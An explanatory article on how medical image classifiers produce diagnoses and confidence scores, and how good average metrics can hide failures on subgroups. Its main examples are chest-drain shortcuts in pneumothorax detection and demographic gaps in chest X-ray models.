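# Hidden subgroups, shortcuts and confident errors in medical imaging AI

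## How an image classifier reaches a diagnosis and a confidence score

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested a chest X-ray model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, well on average. The model missed the condition more often in untreated patients, who are the ones in danger, than in patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it.

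A medical image classifier is a computer program that estimates whether an image, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of a mole, shows a given disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples. Doctors use some classifiers as an aid while also looking at the image themselves. Other classifiers sort cases on their own, and the confidence score for each answer may determine whether a doctor looks at the image at all.

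### From pixels to a call

The Stanford pneumonia detector CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is old for the field but easy to follow, and the model in the opening example is a reproduction of it. The radiograph starts as a grid of roughly 3000 × 2000 pixels. The public dataset behind CheXNet stores it at 1024 × 1024, and CheXNet shrinks it again to 224 × 224, reducing the original six million pixels to about 50,000. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that such shrinking hurts most where the sign of disease is faint, as with a subtle fracture, and least where it is bright and sharp-edged, as with metal.

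The pixels then pass through 121 layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones. These patterns, called features, are learned in training and not specified by anyone. Training keeps whatever patterns help to reproduce the labels, whether or not a radiologist would recognise them as signs of disease. The last layer multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds the results to get a single raw score, z, which can be any positive or negative number.

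The sigmoid function turns the raw score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts a raw score of 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and 4 to 0.98. A second version of CheXNet produces a raw score for each of 14 diseases and applies a separate sigmoid to each score. The results need not add up to 1, since a patient can have several diseases at once.

Where exactly one answer out of several must hold, for example that a breast ultrasound is normal, benign or malignant, designers use the softmax function instead. For class k it gives

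p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

so that the K probabilities always add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two classes, softmax is the same thing as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the two raw scores.

Neither formula guarantees that p is the true probability of disease. For example, only about 1% of the images in CheXNet's source dataset were labelled as pneumonia, so Rajpurkar and colleagues made errors on those images count for more during training, in proportion to their rarity. A network that minimises this weighted error multiplies the true odds of disease by the ratio of negative to positive images, here about 100, so it would give an image with a true 1% chance of pneumonia a score near 0.5.

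The last step is to apply the operating threshold, the score above which the model reports a finding as present. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that this threshold should be based on medical consequences, and that it is a mistake to look for a statistically optimal cut-off. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one performed on a patient with cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

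### Where the labels come from

Training CheXNet took nearly 100,000 labelled images. Radiologists sometimes label images by eye on a fairly large scale. For *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018), they annotated 13,292 radiographs. But most large datasets take their labels from reports radiologists had already written.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built the first version of CheXNet's dataset this way. Their software searched the reports for eight disease names and discarded mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. When they tested it on reports that people had annotated, 90% of the disease labels it assigned matched the annotations. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, a radiologist's review of the later 14-disease version, compared the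 labels with the images instead, using 50 images per label, and found much lower accuracy. Even under a lenient rule, only 46% of the images labelled "fibrosis" plausibly showed it. For "emphysema" the figure was 14%, because the software had mostly picked up subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, rather than the lung disease.

Better software can fix the emphysema mistake, but it cannot supply information missing from the reports. A radiologist writes for a colleague who knows the patient, and leaves out what that colleague already knows or does not need. A whole report may read "no change compared to previous". Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, point out that such a follow-up report can lead to a sick patient being labelled "negative" in the training data.

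Hedged language in radiology reports also makes labelling difficult. The labelling software in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) marks each of 14 findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. It marked consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) as uncertain in 12.8% of studies and present in 6.8%, and whoever trains a model has to decide what to do with the uncertain cases. Language models now do much of this labelling, but the problem remains. *ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on 13 findings, and every system with results broken down by category did worst on "uncertain". Labels are becoming more detailed, though. The labeller in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers 76 kinds of abnormality instead of 13.

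For test sets, researchers more often use a panel of radiologists. Five radiologists set the reference labels for CheXpert's 500 test studies, and four labelled CheXNet's 420 test images. Panel labels are better than labels mined from text, but they are not definitive for a disease as hard to identify on an X-ray as pneumonia. In the CheXNet study, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared each radiologist's labels with those of the other three and the model. The radiologists averaged 0.387 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 at full agreement.

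Even an accurate label usually covers several kinds of case. "Lung cancer" includes solid and partly solid tumours, near the centre of the lung or at its edge. In MURA, a public set of upper-limb X-rays, the single label "abnormal" covers fractures, metal implants and worn joints. According to Oakden-Rayner, radiologists gave that label to 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the worn joints, so a label can be more accurate for some of the conditions it covers than for others.

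### Measuring a classifier

The following table is invented. It shows 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung, sorted by the probability that a model gave them.

| Predicted probability | Patients | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

With an operating threshold of 0.5, the model calls a collapsed lung in the 80 patients of the top two rows. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model calls diseased, here 68 of 100, or 68%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls healthy: 888 of 900, or 98.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are right, 68 of 80, or 85%. (Machine-learning papers often write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value.)

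If the threshold is lowered to 0.1, the third row also counts as positive. Sensitivity rises to 92%, specificity falls to 88% and positive predictive value drops to 46%. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If the model kept that sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 had a collapsed lung, only about 7% of its positive calls would be right.

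The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, and comparing the scores within each pair gives an AUROC of 0.94.

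AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show that a model's probabilities are all too high or all too low. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every probability by 100, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but means that no patient reaches the threshold for treatment.

Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 have the disease. The invented model is perfectly calibrated in every row of the table (32 of 40 is 80%, 8 of 800 is 1%), but real models seldom are. When Van Calster and colleagues checked the ovarian tumour model on 894 new patients, it had a good AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Cases are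 grouped into bins by predicted probability, and the error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each.

Calibration, as described so far, is an average over everyone who receives a given score. A stricter standard would require the probabilities to hold for every kind of patient, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable. They suggest separate calibration plots for chosen subgroups as a partial substitute, but this requires knowing which subgroups to choose.

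### Confidence and deferral

A confidence score is a number attached to a single prediction and meant to be higher when that prediction is more likely to be right. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest score is max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the probability of disease (p) and the probability of no disease (1 − p). A patient with p = 0.90 gets a confidence of 0.90, and one with p = 0.01 gets 0.99, because the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to no disease. With softmax, the equivalent is the largest class probability.

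The formula max(p, 1 − p) gives the probability of the predicted class only when the operating threshold is 0.5, as Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) note in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. If the threshold is 0.1, the 120 patients with p = 0.20 count as positive. Of those 120 predictions, 96 are wrong, but the formula still gives each one a confidence of 0.80. The appropriate score is p itself, 0.20.

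Deferral means passing a case to a human because the system rates its own output as unreliable. In the basic scheme, the system computes a confidence score for each image, accepts its own prediction if the score reaches a chosen cut-off, and otherwise refers the case to a person. With its operating threshold at 0.5, the invented model makes 44 errors in 1,000 patients: 12 false alarms and 32 missed cases. If it defers every case with a confidence below 0.90, a radiologist reads the 160 patients in the two middle rows, who account for 32 of the 44 errors. The error rate in the 840 accepted cases is 1.4%, compared with 4.4% across all 1,000.

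The gain depends on errors being more common among low-confidence cases. This is true in the table because the table was built that way, but it has to be tested for real classifiers. One measure researchers use is the failure-detection AUROC, which applies the same pairwise comparison to the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions.

The invented example still contains 12 errors. In eight of them, the patient has a collapsed lung, but the model assigns a confidence of 0.99 that nothing is wrong. A hospital might accept those eight errors in exchange for automation if they were scattered at random. But they could also be the only eight patients in the table with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. The model would then miss every untreated patient while keeping its perfect calibration and its AUROC of 0.94.

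### Hidden stratification, shortcuts and confident errors

A subgroup is a set of cases within one label that share a clinical, technical or demographic feature. Hidden stratification occurs when a label contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution as examples. A confident error, also called a silent failure, is a wrong output with a high confidence score.

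A shortcut is one cause of hidden stratification, since a model that relies on chest drains will do worse on patients who have none. But a model can also do poorly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. They trained a network to recognise broad classes such as marine mammals. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64% when they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data and changed nothing else.

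The researchers' hospital data are harder to interpret. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone, a less common site, and 90.0% of those that a radiologist had described as subtle. The researchers attributed the two gaps to rarity and faint visual signs. Rarity cannot be the full explanation, because the model found 95.7% of fractures at an even rarer site, although that figure is rough because there were only 29 such cases. Removing a shortcut would not help patients with these less common or subtle fractures. The model would need more examples of their fractures, or images that preserve finer detail.

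## How a good average score hides a failing subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trace hidden stratification to coarse labels such as "lung cancer" and "abnormal". *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, by Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, explains that solid and partly solid lung tumours, for example, reflect different diseases with different outcomes. Cases with the same label can also differ only in how they look. Fluid around a lung collects at the base when the patient stands, but appears as a faint veil over the whole lung when the patient lies down.

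Testing rarely exposes the problem, because the test set usually has the same coarse labels as the training set. A developer can calculate the sensitivity for "lung cancer" but not for partly solid tumours if nobody recorded which tumours were partly solid.

### The arithmetic of the average

AUROC compares every diseased case with every healthy one. Suppose there are N diseased cases, n_g of them in subgroup g, and M healthy cases that serve as the comparison for every subgroup. Let C_g be the number of pairs in which a case from subgroup g scores higher than a healthy case, with ties counting half. Then

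overall AUROC = (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_G) / (N × M)

The AUROC of subgroup g alone is C_g / (n_g × M), so C_g equals n_g × M × AUROC_g. Substituting this into the first formula cancels M and leaves

overall AUROC = (n_1/N) × AUROC_1 + … + (n_G/N) × AUROC_G

The overall AUROC is therefore the average of the subgroup AUROCs, weighted by each subgroup's share of the diseased cases. If 90% of the diseased cases have an AUROC of 0.95 and the other 10% have 0.60, the overall AUROC is 0.855 + 0.060 = 0.915. The model's ranking is not much better than chance for one diseased patient in ten, yet its overall score looks good. The overall AUROC would be 0.905 if the model ranked the smaller subgroup by chance, and 0.955 if it ranked that subgroup perfectly.

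Sensitivity is also an average, so it can hide a failing subgroup in the same way. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a cancer detector that matches doctors at 95% sensitivity, in a population where 5% of cancers belong to a rare, aggressive type. A detector that found every ordinary cancer and missed every aggressive one would score exactly 95%. The doctors would probably miss ordinary cancers instead, because they spend much of their training learning to spot rare and dangerous disease, whereas standard model training penalises all missed cancers equally.

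### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four properties that make a model likely to fail on a subgroup: low prevalence, poor labels, subtle signs and spurious correlations. They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in which each broad class contains five kinds of object in equal numbers. Even so, accuracy on the worst kind could be more than 30 percentage points below the average for its class. When they shuffled the kind labels at random within each class to check that this was not just chance, the variance in accuracy between kinds fell by 66% on average.

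Low prevalence reduces accuracy on a subgroup because training minimizes the total error over all images, and a rare subgroup adds little to that total. The training data also contains few examples of how such cases vary. When the researchers removed three quarters of the mountain pictures from the training data, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, while accuracy on the broad class that includes mountains fell only from 87% to 82%.

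Poor labels make the training data contradictory, because similar images have different labels. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains to 73%. Mislabeling the same share of dolphin pictures lowered accuracy on dolphins by only five points, so the drop in accuracy is hard to predict from the label error rate alone.

When the signs of a disease are subtle, the image may look more like a healthy one than a typical case of the disease. A network can remove most of its error by learning the obvious signs, so ordinary training tends to produce a model that does well on the easy cases.

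Models learn shortcuts from spurious correlations. These shortcuts lower the scores of patients who have the disease but lack the misleading feature, such as those with a collapsed lung and no chest drain.

### Hip fractures and limb radiographs

Medical subgroups often combine several of these properties. The hip-fracture model described earlier missed about 12 of 643 fractures overall, but about seven of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and about four of the 38 subtle ones.

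Sensitivity in both subgroups was significantly below the overall 98.1%, but their AUROCs did not differ significantly from the overall 0.994. This can happen because a faint fracture can score higher than nearly every healthy hip and still fall below the operating threshold, so the model misses it. A developer who broke down only the AUROC by subgroup could have overlooked the lower sensitivity.

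In the MURA limb radiographs, the gap appears in the AUROC itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases labelled "normal" or "abnormal" and tested it on another 714. The AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images with metal hardware, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the worn joints that radiologists had often labelled "normal". Prevalence cannot explain this order, because hardware was the rarest of the abnormalities examined (11%) and degenerative disease the most common (43%). Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, while worn joints have both subtle signs and unreliable labels, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two problems.

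The researchers consider the MURA gap unlikely to matter clinically. Degenerative disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding and seldom leads to rapid complications, so missing it is less serious than missing a hip fracture. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels least accurate for the findings where errors matter least.

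### Age, sex, race and insurance

Subgroups can also be demographic. In the best-known study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public chest X-ray collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

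The pattern was different in the data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the figure for the over-80s came from very few images.

More recent models have not removed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CheXzero, which learned from radiographs paired with written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it did about as well as radiologists or better on three findings, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. The researchers also examined 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection, that the model detected reasonably well overall. Its miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of these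 findings, and its miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 points on 45. Some of these findings had little more than 100 images, so the largest individual gaps are uncertain.

Other results depend on the measure used. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models performed better for men than for women in all three datasets it examined, and worse for the youngest and oldest patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps on CheXpert of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race, measured by the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. That area tends to be larger where a disease is more common, and prevalence in CheXpert varied substantially by race. Some of the 8.7-point gap may therefore reflect differences in prevalence rather than in how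 well the model reads the images.

### Label error, prevalence or threshold?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. They took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was worse for a group overall would make more errors of both kinds. But a single threshold also produces this pattern when it falls at a different point in each group's range of scores, and their models used one threshold for everyone.

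Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* and identified prevalence as a likely reason. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 carried the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. If a model gives higher "no finding" scores to a group that is healthier on average, a shared threshold will also wrongly label more of that group's sick patients "no finding". Developers can correct for this by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds.

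Label error is harder to deal with. If doctors overlooked disease more often in one group, the reports used to make the labels would contain the same mistakes, and so would a test set drawn at random from the same data. Testing on that set would make a model that had learned to repeat the mistakes look fair and one that correctly found the overlooked disease look biased. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from such data whether a model underdiagnoses a group, though they do not suggest that the models were fair.

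Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases. They also argued, correctly, that a higher miss rate harms patients even when lower prevalence explains it. They argued against a separate threshold for each group on practical grounds, because the hospital has to know which group each patient belongs to, small groups give unreliable estimates, and the number of thresholds multiplies when groups overlap. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that hospitals often run imaging models without the demographic information needed to check subgroups.

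Biased labels can cause a gap in accuracy between groups, but a model has to pick up group membership to learn a different rule for each group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) describes a test in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased training cases as healthy, then tested the models on correct labels. When a network could tell the groups apart from the images only with an AUROC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy when the groups were easier to separate. Yang and colleagues could predict sex from CheXzero's internal features with an AUROC of 0.92, and Black race with an AUROC of 0.78.

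*From Detection to Mitigation* argues that label noise is probably not a major cause of the CheXpert gaps, because uncertain labels were not concentrated in any one group. This is weak evidence, since a radiologist who overlooks a disease writes a normal report rather than an uncertain one.

The broadest test of the threshold explanation is *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), which compares 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image networks. At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a significant difference in AUROC between race groups. But false-alarm rates at the shared threshold differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates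 was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and at the second it was 6.

The pattern of errors also fits a difference in thresholds. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40 without the finding, the models raised a false alarm on a median of 13 of 100 images of Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 images of White patients. Among those with the finding, the models detected it in 50 of 100 images of Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 images of White patients. Across all ages, however, the race differences in sensitivity within a hospital were not statistically significant, so the study gives firmer evidence of unequal false alarms than of unequal misses.

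Lotfinia and colleagues also show that comparisons between groups can mislead. When they pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but the race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions. Treating several images of one patient as independent also produced spurious differences. When the researchers shuffled race at random among patients, about half of the tests on false-alarm rates were still significant at the 5% level.

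These results do not prove that the models rank every race group equally well. For a typical model in MIMIC-CXR, an AUROC difference had to be about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests, and the median observed difference was 0.06. The labels at both hospitals also came from radiology reports, so the objection about biased test labels still applies. The threshold explanation does not cover age, because AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models.

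Changing a threshold may also leave most of a problem unsolved. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied rare findings on chest X-rays. A model can rank patients acceptably for these findings and still place most of those with the disease below the threshold. Choosing different thresholds lowered the miss rate in the worst-served group by sex, age, race and insurance, but the overall miss rate for rare findings fell only from 86.6% to 74.1%.

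For some models, the more important subgroup is clinical. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification of regions of interest on mammography* (2025) examined several patient and image characteristics together because they are related. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms.

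## Pneumothorax classifiers and chest drains

Researchers have studied two clinical subgroups of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in particular detail: cases with a chest drain and cases without one. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. It can appear spontaneously or follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* explains that some forms lead to respiratory failure and circulatory collapse if untreated. In a tension pneumothorax, the most urgent form, the air pushes the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest. A chest drain, inserted between the ribs, lets the air out.

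A drain on a radiograph therefore usually means that a doctor has already found the pneumothorax and acted on it. Software can help most when there is no drain yet, because a dangerous pneumothorax that nobody has noticed will almost always be undrained. Not every undrained pneumothorax is an emergency, and doctors often just observe small ones. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) studied a Munich hospital where radiology reports on images with a pneumothorax took 90 minutes on average to arrive, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read such an image. A program that moves urgent images to the front of the queue could shorten that wait, but moving a treated patient forward gains little.

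### The original audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a reproduction of CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images. A radiologist looked through the model's errors, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, and then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as drained or undrained. Drained cases made up 80% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for drained cases and 0.77 for undrained ones.

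Positive predictive value was 0.90 for drained cases and 0.60 for undrained ones. The larger number of drained cases could explain most of this gap, so the AUROCs are better evidence of a difference in performance between the subgroups. If the same false alarms count against both subgroups and there are four drained cases for every undrained one, a model equally sensitive to both could have predictive values of 0.86 and 0.60.

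The reported 80% share of drained cases does not fit those AUROCs. If the comparison images are the same for both subgroups, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the two, and 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 gives 0.91, which is too far from 0.87 for rounding to explain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, later counted 1,692 drained cases among 2,665 pneumothoraces in the NIH test set, or 63%. That share gives 0.88, which matches 0.87 to within rounding. The two shares may describe different images, because Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) report in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* that they received the radiologist's labels for only 1,592 images. The reason for the mismatch is not known. It affects how far the overall AUROC is above the AUROC for undrained cases, but not the gap of 0.17 between the subgroups.

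### Replications on other images

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduces the result on NIH images, using drain labels from a separate detection model. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* by changing the training data as well. They trained networks on CheXpert images, half of which showed a pneumothorax, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test used 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs.

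| Training images | CheXpert, drained | CheXpert, undrained | NIH, drained | NIH, undrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as many images raised every score, but the gap shrank only from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH images. This is expected of a shortcut, because more images from the same hospital contain the same link between drains and pneumothorax.

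Size differences are unlikely to explain why classifiers do worse on pneumothoraces without a chest drain. Rueckel and colleagues tested several models on 3,062 Munich radiographs of patients lying down, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. Among one-sided cases, the air gap was under 1 cm in 40% of those with a drain and 41% of those without, and over 2 cm in 28% and 32%, respectively. Yet one prototype, trained on public images, had an AUROC of 0.767 for cases with a drain and 0.601 for cases without.

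The same prototype did no better than chance when the researchers tested it on pneumothorax patients without a tube and patients with healthy lungs who had one. When only the pneumothorax patients had tubes, its AUROC was 0.856. A later prototype, trained on images with the trapped air outlined, narrowed the gap to 0.892 against 0.831. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, and the prototypes were internal.

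Neural networks can also detect undrained pneumothoraces. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed without any drained images, both with AUROCs above 0.94. Using a large pretrained model does not guarantee this ability. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), simple classifiers built on such models' features performed at chance on small undrained pneumothoraces.

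### A gap between men and women

A shortcut can also make a model perform differently across demographic groups. Earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax models worked better for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. A later team rejected breast shadows as the reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the gap to chest drains.

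Their models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with a drain, for both sexes and in both NIH and CheXpert. In CheXpert, this included patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The shortcut will therefore affect accuracy differently for men and women if one sex has drains more often. Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain. In CheXpert, the imbalance was among patients without a pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. Those drains raise the scores of patients who should score low, so they should reduce the AUROC more for men.

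On CheXpert test images with the natural distribution of drains, the AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains in the two groups, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). The comparison used ten runs on overlapping data, so the p-values mainly show how consistent the difference was across runs and are weaker evidence of whether it would recur in new patients. The patients on whom the models did worst also had a different mix of other diseases, which they acknowledge as another possible cause.

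If drains are the main cause, adjusting the model separately for men and women would correct for the wrong variable. Untreated men and women would both still be at a disadvantage compared with patients who have a drain.

The researchers suspect a similar mechanism in the classification of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They checked 100 atelectasis-free images from the cluster where the model did worst and found ECG cables in 95% of them, compared with 10% in the cluster where it did best.

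### How reliable are the drain labels?

Neither the NIH dataset nor CheXpert includes chest drain labels, so each research group has had to make or borrow them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no medical imaging experience label the images. The students studied published guides and discarded images they could not agree on. Cheplygina and colleagues used a similar method to build NEATX, a public set of tube labels. Two annotators without medical training examined 3,709 NIH images with a pneumothorax, and the researchers kept the 3,543 on which both were certain.

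These labels agree fairly well with expert labels. A drain detector trained on the NEATX labels had an AUROC of 0.92 on held-out non-expert labels, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets of labels from a radiologist. But discarding uncertain images probably removes many faint or partly hidden drains. Cheplygina and colleagues consider non-expert labels useful for training, but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

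Machine-made labels add more error. NEATX covers only NIH images with a pneumothorax, so *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used a detector trained on it to label the rest. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images from the dataset and found a visible drain in three that the detector had labelled as having none, though five images are far too few to estimate an error rate. A larger concern is that the detector labelled 46% of the NIH test images without a pneumothorax as having a drain. The corresponding figure was 13% in Munich and 15% to 23% in the CheXpert sample. Differences between hospitals may explain some of the gap, but the detector was trained only on patients with a pneumothorax and may also be finding drains that are not there.

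Newer studies face the same difficulty. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a CheXpert drain detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images and keeps only roughly the top and bottom tenths of its predictions. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) was 97.1% accurate on held-out NEATX images. That test set contains only images on which both annotators were certain, so accuracy on ordinary images is probably lower.

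Random labelling errors tend to hide a drain gap, not create one. Suppose a share a of the "drained" group actually has no drain, and a share b of the "undrained" group actually has one. If the mislabelled cases are otherwise typical, then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

If a tenth of each group were mislabelled, a true AUROC gap of 0.17 would appear as 0.14. Labelling errors matter more for results that depend on exactly how common drains are, such as the comparison between men and women. Olesen and colleagues urge caution because published drain counts for the NIH images conflict.

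### A commercial model without the gap

The best evidence that a classifier can avoid this failure comes from *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021). It tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product, on 2,557 chest X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. Three chest radiologists set the reference labels, with access to any earlier or later images and CT reports. The AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax.

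The researchers recalculated the AUROC for four subgroups: patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. They counted a subgroup as non-inferior if its AUROC was credibly no more than 0.05 below the overall value, and all four passed for both kinds of pneumothorax. A margin of 0.05 is generous when the overall AUROC is 0.98, but the drain result does not depend on it, because the AUROC without drains was slightly higher than the overall value, at 0.986 for simple and 0.998 for tension pneumothorax.

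Seah and colleagues attribute this to broader labelling. CheXNet's 14 training labels did not include drains, whereas Annalise CXR was trained to report 124 findings, including drains. A network that must report drains and pneumothorax separately is penalised in training whenever it mistakes one for the other. The researchers point out that AUROC fell most, to 0.968 for simple pneumothorax, in patients who were not upright, and that posture was the only subgroup feature missing from the 124 labels. This is weak support, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. They did not train the same network without the extra labels, so the benefit of broader labelling remains a hypothesis.

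Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, who had led the original audit. The test images came from the same population as the training images and included only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces without drains. When the researchers tested this undrained subgroup, they also removed patients with drains from the comparison group. That made the test easier than the Munich one, where the comparison group was patients with healthy lungs and tubes. Even so, a model that depended heavily on drains could hardly have scored 0.986 on patients without them.

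The product has some outside support. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compares the same version with radiologists' reports on 1,404 trauma cases, using CT as the reference. The software was significantly better at identifying pneumothorax, but that result is for pneumothorax as a whole.

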